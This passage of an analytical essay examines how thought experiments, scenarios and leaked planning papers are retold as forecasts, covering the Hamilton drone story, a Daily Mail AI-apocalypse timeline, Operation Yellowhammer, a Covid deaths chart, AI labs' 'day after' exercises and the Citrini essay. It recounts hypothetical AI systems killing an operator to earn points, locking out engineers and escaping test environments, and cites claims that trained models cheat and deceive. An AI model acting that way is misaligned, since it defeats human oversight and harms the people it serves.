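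Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for model summaries as for human-written ones. This doesn't mean that broad generalisations were 4.85 times as likely, because odds are not probabilities. If 20 in 100 human summaries had overgeneralised, the ratio would imply about 55 in 100 model summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more common.

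Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not describe current ones. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. They tested chatbots on research papers, whose findings are usually limited to the group of people studied, whereas the events in a scenario happen only within the story. It is an open question whether chatbots drop "in this scenario" as readily as "in this sample", though both are short phrases that a summary can omit and still be grammatical.

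### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to a report the society later posted on its website, Hamilton described training an AI-controlled drone in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. In this account, the system earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because the operator sometimes withheld approval and so kept it from earning them. After the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it attacked the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

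News organisations around the world reported that a military AI had killed its operator in a simulated test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the society updated its post with a clarification from Hamilton, who said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

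This mistake is misattribution, which differs from the loss of a caveat. Suppose Hamilton had said that a drone trained in this way could turn on its operator, and a newspaper had written that such drones will do so. Restoring "could" would have corrected the newspaper's sentence. But adding a caveat doesn't correct the claim that the Air Force ran a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. Saying that a drone *may* have killed its operator in a test would have been just as misleading about where the story came from, because it would still have presented the story as a test result.

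The difference between a thought experiment and a simulation matters to anyone who treats the story as evidence. A thought experiment can show that a scoring rule rewards killing the operator, but a simulation is needed to show that a particular system trained under that rule finds and uses the strategy, and many simulations are needed to show how often. People who believed the first reports thought they had learned something about how AI systems behave, but the story was only an argument about how one might behave.

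Hamilton seems to have introduced the error himself. The society's post quoted him describing the training in the past tense, as something his side had done, so journalists who quoted him accurately spread a false account. Comparing a news story with its source is a good way to catch a missing condition, but it would not have caught this error before 2 June. To find it, someone would have had to ask the Air Force for a record of the test.

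The story kept circulating after the correction. In October 2025 the Daily Mail interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and a blogger reposted the article. The repost, *I’ve seen AI try to ESCAPE labs. The apocalypse is here!* (seemorerocks, 2025), lists the drone among several alarming incidents, after a robot that wandered out of a Russian laboratory. The drone "was said to have" killed its operator, and the next paragraph adds that the Air Force later "played down" the scenario as hypothetical.

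The Mail included the correction, more than two years after the event, but put it after the story. In the sleeper-effect experiments, a warning loses its influence fastest in that position. "Played down" also makes it sound as though the Air Force were embarrassed by a real incident.

### An apocalypse, minute by minute

In November 2026 the Daily Mail published a story that was open to both kinds of error. Its reporter Guy Adams described how an AI apocalypse might unfold over a single day. Reprints in several languages all reported that he spoke to leading experts and asked several AI platforms to describe the events minute by minute.

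The plot begins with faulty software in a data centre on the American East Coast. The AI system running the centre has instructions to protect confidential data and to keep vital services working. Isolating the damaged networks would be the safest repair, but it would cut off banks, government services and electricity. The system decides to repair the fault while everything keeps running, and locks out the human engineers so they can't slow it down. Identical systems in dozens of countries receive the same faulty update and do the same. Keeping so many engineers out uses up computing power, so the machines begin to treat people as an enemy. A hospital patient becomes the first casualty, share prices swing wildly, and intelligence agencies suspect a hostile state.

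The scenario mixes real events with invented ones. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa published a long version that cites an Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025 and a stock exchange fault that briefly showed a 99.9% fall in the price of Berkshire Hathaway. Real people appear too. An emergency call wakes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, while the prime minister is left to sleep. The true details make the early steps believable, since data centres do fail, but none of the real outages involved an AI system that locked out its engineers and turned on them.

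The reprints differ in how much they told readers about all this. The headlines below are in translation, apart from the last.

| Version | Headline | Credits the Mail | Mentions the AI platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Chasa (Bulgarian) | AI "will" destroy the world, minute by minute | Yes | Yes |
| Newsbomb's *Λεπτό προς λεπτό* (Greek) | How the AI apocalypse "would" wipe out humanity in a few hours | Yes | Yes |
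| Newsbomb's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Greek) | What will happen to humanity "if" AI brings the apocalypse | Yes | Yes |
| HeadTopics' *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years* (English) | As in the title | No | No |

A Romanian version also credited the Mail. It opened by asking how an AI apocalypse "could" destroy humanity, then promised that experts would explain, hour by hour, how everything will unfold. It mentioned only later that Adams had also put the question to chatbots, so the timetable credited to experts was partly written by AI.

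The two Greek versions appeared on the same site but differed, which suggests that the choice of editor mattered more than the language. One version used "if" in its headline and attributed a chilling "scenario" to the Mail. The other kept "would" in its headline, but its introduction mistakenly presented Christiano's three years as the optimistic scenario and one needing less than 24 hours as perhaps likelier.

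Those two periods measure different things. Three years is the time within which Christiano thinks a takeover might happen. Twenty-four hours is how long the crisis in Adams's story lasts once it has begun, and the story gives no date for its beginning. By comparing the two, Newsbomb treated the length of a fictional crisis as a forecast of when a takeover would happen, and then rated that forecast as more likely than Christiano's.

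Gazzetta.gr's *Λεπτό προς λεπτό* reproduced only the headline, Christiano's warning and the claim about 24 hours, with a link to the rest. The excerpt left out details that may well lead readers of the full version to recognise a thriller, such as a sleeping prime minister and machines that resent being interrupted.

The aggregator HeadTopics kept much of the plot but omitted its origin. It called the events a "hypothetical crisis", but it didn't name the Mail, Adams or the chatbots, and it presented the data-centre story as a way to understand the danger that the experts had described. It also announced that a takeover or catastrophic failure was "imminent". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. HeadTopics took this to mean that such threats were "statistically probable", although an event with a chance of 10%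 or a little more is much more likely not to happen.

The dates also vary. The Bulgarian and Romanian versions place Christiano's lecture "this month", while HeadTopics has "this week". Two of the translations date a Microsoft email failure to 12 November, but the aggregator's text has "last Thursday". Relative dates like these refer to a different time if someone reposts the text unchanged a fortnight later.

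Most of the versions open by quoting the same warnings from Christiano, Hubinger, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The five were talking about different things. Hinton said that people could use AI to carry out a major attack within two years. Gates said that the technology already had the power to cause a billion deaths, which is a claim about what it could do, not what is likely. Amodei was concerned that a network of hijacked devices might take over the internet. Only Christiano and Hubinger said how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and none of the five quotations describes a faulty update in a data centre.

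These warnings give very little support to the invented sequence, but placing them above it invites readers to treat them as evidence for it. Suppose a reader accepts a 10% chance of Hubinger's catastrophe and thinks that one such catastrophe in a hundred would start roughly as Adams describes. The chance of that story is then 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and adding the hospital, the stock markets and the phone call to MI5 lowers it further.

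The chatbots' output is no evidence that the scenario is likely, because a chatbot asked for a minute-by-minute apocalypse will write one whether or not it is likely. The experts Adams interviewed might have known something useful, but the reprints don't separate their contributions from the chatbots', so readers can't weigh them differently.

Some versions also overstated Christiano's role at OpenAI. HeadTopics and the Romanian version called him an executive on its board. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, correctly describes him as a member of the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial company. Readers might take an executive's warning as a disclosure by the firm, based on what its managers had seen. Christiano was giving a personal opinion, and the transcript's introduction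 states that he does not work at OpenAI. 24 Chasa correctly identified him as a board member, but attributed to him the fear that computers will come to see people as an enemy to destroy. His own explanation was that training teaches AI systems to pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and deceive to get them.

None of this shows how many people believed the timetable. Some copies reached almost nobody. Achaia News, a local Greek site, reposted the version with "if" in the headline as *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The repost listed its author as "admin30", and its page counter showed 36 views.

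## Private planning documents that become public

Retellings of leaked planning documents omit conditions and probabilities, as retellings of public texts do, but they are harder to check. Anyone who doubts a retelling of Christiano's lecture can read the transcript, whereas the organisation that wrote a leaked document may have published nothing and may refuse to discuss leaks.

Officials write planning papers for colleagues who already know what the papers are for. Those colleagues may also have the other scenarios in the set, a covering note that defines the terms and, a few weeks later, a revised version. Someone who gives a journalist a few pages usually includes none of this context, so outsiders can't tell whether the pages are still current.

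Leakers also choose what to leak, and someone who wants to change a policy will look for the page that best supports their case. If a ministry holds 20 scenarios and an official leaks the worst, the public sees only that one, even if the ministry thinks the other 19 are far more likely. Some readers then take the secrecy as a sign that the authors believe what they wrote.

### Operation Yellowhammer

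On 18 August 2019 the Sunday Times published a leaked British government paper on what would follow if the United Kingdom left the European Union without a deal that October. The paper came from Operation Yellowhammer, the programme that prepared for such an exit. In the paper's scenario, up to 85% of lorries might not be ready for French customs, and traffic across the Channel could fall to 40–60% of its normal level within a day. Some fresh food would become scarcer, and medicines could be delayed.

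Nobody disputed that all of this depended on there being no deal. The argument was about whether, without a deal, the paper described what officials expected or the worst they should prepare for. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the preparations, called it a worst case. But the Sunday Times said the documents mentioned a "base scenario", as Euronews (2019) reported. A government source had also told the newspaper that these were "likely, basic, reasonable scenarios". Michigan Public (2019) reported both that remark and a rebuttal from insiders, who told the Financial Times that the scenario was not realistic.

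Some outlets reported only the more alarming interpretation. Citing the Times, the South China Morning Post's *No-deal Brexit warning* said that the government's "forecasts" set out the most likely effects. The Scottish newspaper The Herald said that the file read like a worst case but "actually details the most likely outcomes".

The UK government released its own copy of *Operation Yellowhammer* on 12 September 2019, after the House of Commons voted to demand it. This copy was headed "HMG Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions", whereas the leaked text was headed "Base scenario". The rest was nearly the same, and many of the small differences look like a newspaper's copy-editing. But the government withheld one paragraph that appeared in the leak, which said that tariffs would close two oil refineries and lead to about 2,000 job losses.

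The UK government's *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) denied that officials had used the new heading to relabel an embarrassing forecast. It said "base scenario" had referred to a few starting points, such as the date of exit and the UK's legal status afterwards, on which officials then built worst-case assumptions. The leaked text fits that explanation, since the phrase appears above a list of such starting points.

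The factsheet was a rebuttal by an interested party, but it cited a March 2019 report by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending. According to that report, departments were already working to a reasonable worst case. This is better evidence than anything either side said in August, because in March there was no leak to explain. The Scottish Government said that its own copy was labelled a base scenario. According to the factsheet, that copy came with an explainer, which the newspaper's readers did not have. It defined a reasonable worst case as "the worst plausible, not most likely, manifestation of the risk".

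The worst-case reading is therefore better supported, but it doesn't fit every sentence. The paper said that lorries could wait up to two and a half days "in a reasonable worst-case scenario", which would be odd to add if every line described one. It rated a failure in the supply of water-treatment chemicals as unlikely, and said flatly that demand for energy "will be met". Departmental initials follow each item, and the departments do not seem to have worked to a common standard. To learn how likely a particular shortage was, a reader had to check its entry, which might not give the answer.

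The two sides also disagreed about the paper's age. According to Gulf Times' *Official documents set out no-deal risks*, the Sunday Times said officials had compiled it that month, while a government source said it dated from a time when ministers were blocking preparations. The source blamed the leak on an unnamed former minister who wanted to influence talks with the EU. The factsheet later described the paper as the most recent complete version, although it was based largely on assumptions from the previous government, which had left office in July.

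Events never tested the paper's claims, because the UK left with a deal in January 2020.

### 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, as Boris Johnson considered a second national lockdown for England, the BBC reported on leaked papers that officials had shown him. One chart compared several models of daily Covid deaths, which had peaked at a little over 1,000 in the spring. One model went above 4,000 a day if the government brought in no new policies, while most peaked at about 2,000, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. Laura Kuenssberg, the BBC's political editor, wrote in *Covid-19* that "the central expectation is not that high".

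Other journalists dropped some of these details. In The Independent, Merrick kept the condition but attributed the highest figure to "scientists", saying they had warned Johnson that more than 4,000 people could be dying every day without a lockdown. In The Spectator, Nelson described the leak as "using current data".

The chart was already out of date. SPI-M-O's *SPI M preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020), a paper from the government's modelling group, shows that four academic teams had done the work between 9 and 19 October. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, explained the assumptions to MPs on 3 November, in evidence printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). The teams were told to assume that R, the average number of people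 each infected person infects, was between 1.3 and 1.5 and might rise by 10% over the winter. They also assumed that policy and behaviour would stay the same and that nobody could catch the virus twice. The work was meant to help planners write a new reasonable worst case.

By the day of the leak, the official estimate of R for the UK was between 1.1 and 1.3. SPI-M-O warned that the height and timing of the peak were "very sensitive" to the assumptions, and simple arithmetic shows why. If immunity is ignored, ten rounds of infection multiply the number of new cases by

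1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 when R is 1.5, but only 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 when R is 1.2.

Vallance presented the chart at a televised press conference that evening. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) label it "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS" and date its source to the week of 9 October. But people who had read the figure of 4,000 deaths that morning saw the label only afterwards, and in the sleeper-effect experiments warnings worked least well when they came after the message. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020), the Labour peer Lord Rooker guessed that the leak had rushed the event, and complained that the date was in the small print.

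Two days after the press conference, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, compared the curves with the deaths recorded by then. They had to read the values off the chart with software, so the projected figures are approximate.

| Source | Deaths a day in England on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge model (the one that passed 4,000) | 1,000 |
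| Imperial College London model | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine model | 266 |
| Warwick model | 234 |
| Recorded deaths, averaged | just over 200 |

The highest curve was already nearly five times too high. A failed condition can explain why the 510,000 deaths in the Imperial study of March 2020 didn't occur, but it can't easily explain this error. Regional restrictions had begun in most places on 14 October, but people who die of Covid were usually infected weeks earlier, so the restrictions could have prevented few deaths by 1 November. The other teams had the same instructions about R, and two of them came close. The comparison counts against the Cambridge curve, although it can't show how many people would have died in December without a lockdown.

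Cambridge's biostatistics unit also produced regular short-term projections, which had been falling. It projected 588 deaths for 30 October on 12 October, 324 for 31 October on 21 October, and 241 for 5 November a week later. The BBC's *Covid* reported that a lower estimate had been available before the briefing, but also called the 4,000 scenario a "forecast".

At the hearing on 3 November, the Labour MP Graham Stringer told Vallance that most viewers would remember 4,000 deaths a day whatever the caveats. Vallance replied that he had presented the figure as a scenario, and said he regretted it if this had not come across. He wanted people to concentrate instead on the six-week projections that all the modelling groups had agreed on. These showed that, if nothing changed, hospital admissions would pass their spring peak towards the end of November and deaths would reach theirs in mid-December.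 Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, pointed out that one slide showed deaths at two to four times the spring peak, while the next showed hospital admissions only about 25% above their spring peak.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, responded on 5 November. It complained about missing information rather than the size of any number, and did not mention the 4,000 figure. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, it noted that the government had published the sources for the slides three days late. Johnson had also referred to the reasonable worst case at the briefing, although the data and assumptions behind it were not public. In *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, a letter to Vallance, the head of the regulator asked governments to release a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they cite it in public (Humpherson,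 2020).

The regulator also argued that publishing promptly removes the need for leaks. That may be true of officials who leak because they think the public should see the evidence, but timely publication would not stop someone who leaks to force a decision.

Journalists sometimes keep the caveat. The Independent's *Coronavirus* covered an earlier leak, of a worst case from July with 85,000 deaths, and told readers that it was not a forecast. That didn't mean events would turn out milder, because a reasonable worst case isn't an upper limit. The July scenario had 12,000 to 13,000 new infections a day in England throughout October, but by the middle of the month scientists estimated the true number at between 43,000 and 74,000.

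### From secrecy to belief

People who treat a leaked paper as an organisation's real opinion are relying on roughly this argument. Organisations slant what they say in public, but have no reason to deceive themselves. A private paper therefore shows what they believe, and their beliefs are probably true because they know more than outsiders.

Private papers can be shaded for their audience, just as a company's public statements can be shaded for investors and regulators, or a government's for voters. A department may want a larger budget, and an adviser may want a minister to act. The BBC understood that Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, had used the 4,000 chart in the meetings where ministers decided on the lockdown. Nothing suggests that they meant to mislead anyone, but a chart shown in such a meeting is partly meant to persuade.

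Even a perfectly candid paper covers only the question it was written to answer. The Yellowhammer factsheet called the planning assumptions "deliberately stretching". An official who has to describe the worst plausible case is being honest in making it severe, but the description doesn't reveal what that official expects to happen.

The weakest step is assuming that authors hide a scenario because they believe it. Whitty told MPs that officials might withhold a scenario they don't believe because people misread extreme projections as "This is what is going to happen", when the point of a worst case is to ask whether the government needs to act to prevent it. He favoured publishing as much as possible, but understood why the officials who owned the document would hesitate. He was defending colleagues, so his account isn't neutral, but there are many other reasons for secrecy that have nothing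 to do with likelihood. The Yellowhammer refinery paragraph was commercially sensitive, and a company that rehearses a cyberattack will not want to show attackers which defences failed.

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much secrecy should count. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an organisation expects the event in its scenario. If the organisation keeps private 90% of the scenarios it expects and 80% of those it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the estimate rises only to 22%. If it normally publishes its scenarios, and keeps private 40% of those it expects but only 10% of the rest, the ratio is 4 and the estimate rises to 50%. Secrecy is informative when it is unusual for that organisation, and governments and companies routinely keep most of their contingency plans private. Where Whitty's reason is the main reason for secrecy,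 the ratio falls below 1 and secrecy slightly lowers the estimate.

The decision to plan for a disaster also reveals little about how likely the planners think it is. If an exercise costs £100,000 and would reduce the damage from a disaster by £10 million, it is worth holding whenever the chance of the disaster is above 1%.

A sincere belief can still be wrong. The Cambridge curve came from specialists with access to good data, and it was far too high within three weeks. Insiders sometimes know things that outsiders don't, so a private statement that gives a probability deserves attention, especially if it contradicts the organisation's public statements. In the Yellowhammer case, an anonymous source describing the paper said the effects were likely, which is weaker evidence than an estimate in the paper would have been.

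The inference works better for a document like the draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, which leaked in March 2026. The draft described a system that already existed, and Anthropic largely confirmed the description. Anthropic had written the draft for eventual publication, so the company was presumably ready to stand behind most of it. Outsiders could also ask whether the description was accurate, which they can't do with an imagined catastrophe. If such a draft also includes claims about what criminals will do with the model, those claims are still forecasts.

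### Rehearsing "the day after"

The main AI case is a report by the news site Axios on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophe and its political consequences. No document was leaked, and the article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), quoted no plan, so nobody outside the companies can check what the scenarios assumed or whether they carried a label.

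The exercises she described mainly cover what happens after a disaster. They begin with a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or a person who finds a new way to misuse an available model. The public and politicians then turn on the industry. Planners assume that the Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, will try to shut AI down quickly. They also assume this will be difficult, because the economy depends on investment in AI and anyone can already download many capable models. Much of the work is preparing to educate members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow.

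In the notation used earlier, the catastrophe is the assumption A, and the exercise explores what might follow from it. A team can spend a day on this without discussing how likely A is. The Democratic gains were the same kind of assumption, since the elections were still weeks away.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". OpenAI could truthfully say this even about a scenario it considered 90% likely. Anthropic declined to comment, which is little evidence of what it expects, because companies decline to comment on both true and false stories.

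In the same article, Curi wrote that many leading researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to 12 months. She did not attribute either claim to the exercises. But it is easy to confuse these beliefs with the exercises, because she wrote in the second sentence that the executives holding them "anticipate" a large-scale event, which can mean either that they expect one or that they are preparing for one.

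Later reports mostly used the word "expect". Digital Trends' headline, *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, attributed the views of unnamed individuals to the companies, one of which had just said that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The Czech public broadcaster ČT24 published *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, which says that AI leaders are waiting for the "AIpocalypse" and fear the public's anger. It translated "anticipate" with a Czech verb that means "expect", and left out OpenAI's statement. It also concluded that the companies worry more about angry voters than about the harm itself. That doesn't follow from an exercise about the political aftermath, since the same companies may hold other exercises on preventing the attack.

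Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* said in a single sentence that the exercises prepare for an incident that many experts believe would happen within six to 12 months. Its descriptions of the exercises and the timetable are each close to what Axios reported, but combining them suggests that the timetable came out of the planning. The article does quote OpenAI's statement immediately afterwards.

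Shorter versions had less room for the distinction. Within hours, Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) reproduced the scoop's first two sentences, which included the word "anticipate" but not OpenAI's reply. The headline of Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) applied the insiders' belief directly to the event in the exercise.

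Digital Trends also changed a fact. Axios had described a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, as an example of the damage one person can do. Digital Trends wrote that "rogue AI agents" had reportedly hit two banks, which made a human's crime look like an early case of the escape that the companies were rehearsing. But the article also reported OpenAI's position and ended by saying that none of the planning proves a catastrophe will happen.

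NDTV's retelling, *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, erred in the other direction. It kept OpenAI's statement and the timeframe of six to 12 months, but said that some researchers and executives consider a major incident "a serious possibility", where Axios had written "inevitable". NDTV's readers would underestimate how sure these people were.

The real forecast here is the insiders' expectation of a major event within six to 12 months. It gives an outcome and a period, and "believe" implies a probability above one half, so it should not be dismissed as scenario planning. But it is hard to use, because Axios did not say how many people it had asked, how many disagreed or what probability any of them gave. Counting from the article's date, the period ends between April and October 2027, but nobody defined a "major event". The South Korean thefts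 evidently did not qualify. If a cyberattack closes one country's banks for a day in 2027, the insiders and a sceptic could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

The belief that an incident is inevitable is an even weaker forecast. It has no date, so no number of years without an incident would count against it.

Readers who combine the forecast with the exercises may also count the same evidence twice. Executives may be rehearsing because they expect an attack within a year, but Axios had already reported that belief. If the rehearsals are only a routine precaution, like the Pentagon's war games, they are almost no evidence of how likely an attack is.

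## Fiction written as a report from the future: the Citrini essay

The Citrini essay was public from the start, unlike the exercises in the Axios story, whose assumptions nobody outside the AI companies could check. It began, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Within days, headlines described it as a prediction of economic collapse, and several commentators blamed it for a fall in share prices.

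Citrini Research is an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023. According to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), its early calls on AI and weight-loss drugs made it the top financial newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the firm published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known by its other title, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay was based on an idea from Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur.

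After a short preface, the essay becomes a memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on how AI wrecked the American economy. The preface says the only aim was to model a neglected scenario and prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes with large losses.

### How the economy fails in the story

The story assumes that AI works as well as investors hope. By 2026 coding tools are good enough for a company to threaten to write its own software, so its suppliers have to cut their prices. The suppliers lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are cutting staff too, and because the suppliers charge per employee, a customer that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licences.

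| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nears 8,000. The software company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its workforce. |
| Early 2027 | AI agents do people's shopping. They look for the lowest price every time and avoid card fees, which hurts DoorDash and American Express. |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The United States is in recession. |
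| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000. Zendesk, another software company, defaults on $5 billion of debt. |
| November 2027 | Markets crash. Life insurers turn out to have put customers' savings into loans like Zendesk's. |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 high. Home values in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. |

In an ordinary recession, companies short of money invest less. To explain why companies in its scenario keep buying AI, the essay describes one that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by 14%, so weak sales give it a reason to buy even more AI. The people it lays off spend less, so other companies sell less and cut staff too. The essay calls this a loop "with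 no natural brake".

The job losses do unusual damage because they fall on people with high incomes. The essay says that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. The same people hold many of the country's safest mortgages, so by the end of the story lenders start to doubt those loans too.

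### A label against 7,000 words

In the sleeper-effect experiments, a warning worked best when it came before the message, and the Citrini essay's warning comes first. The essay also drops the fiction at the end and reminds readers that it is February 2026 and that the loops have not begun. Poor placement of the warning therefore can't explain why so many people read the essay as a prediction.

The past tense is a more likely reason. Most retellings of Christiano's lecture went wrong when someone dropped a condition, but the sentences in the body of this essay contain no conditions. Even someone who quotes "Software-backed loans began defaulting in Q3 2027" exactly passes on an unqualified statement. The only caveats are in the preface and the closing lines, so an extract from anywhere else omits them.

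The essay also looks like the documents investors use. Its date line shows the real date crossed out beside the invented one. It reports unemployment 0.3 points above what the story's analysts expected. Its headlines are in capitals and credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, with dates in 2026 and 2027. Real companies appear with their ticker symbols, and Kevin Warsh, as head of the Federal Reserve, comments on the crash. The essay moves directly from true history, such as the 2022 purchase of Zendesk for $10.2 billion, to the invented default. The narrator also mentions a January 2027 memo in which the firm told investors they were underestimating the danger, which gives the fictional Citrini a record of being right.

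Details like these make a story seem more likely, as they did for the forecasters in Istanbul. They also made the essay useful to investors. A version about "a delivery company" would have been harder to mistake for research, but an owner of DoorDash shares would have learned much less from it about which of the company's advantages an AI agent might remove.

The label doesn't cover the whole text, either. The Citrini essay drops the fictional voice in its closing lines, where its authors say they are certain that some of the scenario won't happen and "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate". They add that the premium on human intelligence "will narrow". These are forecasts, and the opening line doesn't tell readers to expect any.

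### "Crash markets 38%"

The retellings often kept the label but used a verb that contradicted it. Lichtenberg calls the essay "financial fiction" but writes that it "predicts a bloodbath" in private credit (lending by investment firms instead of banks). Fortune, Lichtenberg's magazine, had already published *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop* (2026), and another Fortune article (2026) introduced the layoffs with "Citrini forecasts". Kanchwala (2026) mentions an "imagined timeline" in the text of *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, but the headline presents the devastation without any condition.

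Critics also read the essay as a forecast. Bordoloi (2026), in *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market*, dismisses it as "AI apocalypse porn". The article's preview text attributes to the report the claim that AI "will" eliminate white-collar jobs and "crash markets 38%".

The 38% figure also appears without its starting point, a peak that the S&P 500 had not reached when the essay was published. The index closed at about 6,910 on the Friday before publication, and in the story it first climbs to nearly 8,000. A 38% fall from there leaves it at about 4,960, or 28% below that Friday's close. A reader who takes the preview to mean a 38% fall from Friday's close would expect about 4,280.

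*Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*, an article on the Turkish broadcaster's site TRT Haber, used a verb meaning "predicts" for the claim that AI assistants will manage deliveries more cheaply. It also translated "intelligence" in the essay's title as *istihbarat*, which means the kind of intelligence that spies gather.

Telling readers that the essay was only a scenario did not always make much difference. InvestorPlace's *What If AI Working Is the Real Problem?* (2026), a newsletter for investors, said the essay was neither a forecast nor a prediction, then continued "With that caveat aside" and promised advice on where to keep their money safe. That is a reasonable use of a scenario, since people insure against things they don't expect. But the newsletter gave no probability, so readers couldn't tell how much safety was worth paying for.

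### The next trading day

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.04%, the Dow Jones 1.66% and the Nasdaq 1.13%, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Shares in some companies fell much further. The figures below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* and TRT Haber.

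| Company | Fall | Does the essay name it? | What market reports connected with the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic's announcement of a tool for updating programs in COBOL, an old computer language |
| CrowdStrike | nearly 10% | No | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in software |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Doubts about the software companies it owns, and limits on withdrawals at a rival, Blue Owl |
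| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | The essay |
| Ares | 7.0% | No | The same as KKR |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | The essay |

McLean (2026), in *The Doomsday Trade*, argues that the essay caused the fall. She writes that the market lost about $700 billion despite the disclaimer, almost all of it in the first hour. Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone seemed to have nothing in common except that the essay mentioned them. The essay had spread widely before trading began, and TheStreet Pro reported that the well-known investor Michael Burry had drawn attention to it.

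But the two largest falls in the table belong to companies that the essay doesn't name, and both had news of their own. KKR and Ares are similar businesses, but the essay names only KKR, which fell about two percentage points more. One pair of companies isn't enough to measure the essay's effect, but it suggests that much of the selling would have happened anyway. American Express and DoorDash are better evidence of an effect, because the essay describes in detail how AI agents would ruin their businesses.

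Investors were also worried about trade policy. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on Friday. He announced a 10% replacement rate the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. The Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) put the tariffs first and AI second. *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears*, a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business, gave both causes.

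The timing is ambiguous. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it fell. The essay had come out the day before, so traders who read it overnight did not all rush to sell at the open. They may have sold once they saw others selling.

Fears about AI had also pushed the market down before Citrini's essay. On 12 February, ten days before the essay appeared, investors sold companies they thought AI would hurt, and the S&P 500 lost 1.6% (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). It fell less than that on 23 February.

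The essay therefore probably pushed down a few shares that it discussed closely and contributed something to a fall that had other causes. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) judged the essay's effect about right when it said the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Fahrutdinov, in *Alchemist" who earned 200%*, went much further and credited van Geelen with triggering "one of the most remarkable stock market crashes in recent times", though the S&P 500 had fallen about 1%. Blaming the essay for the whole $700 billion also assumes that the tariffs had no effect on share prices.

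### Answering it as a forecast

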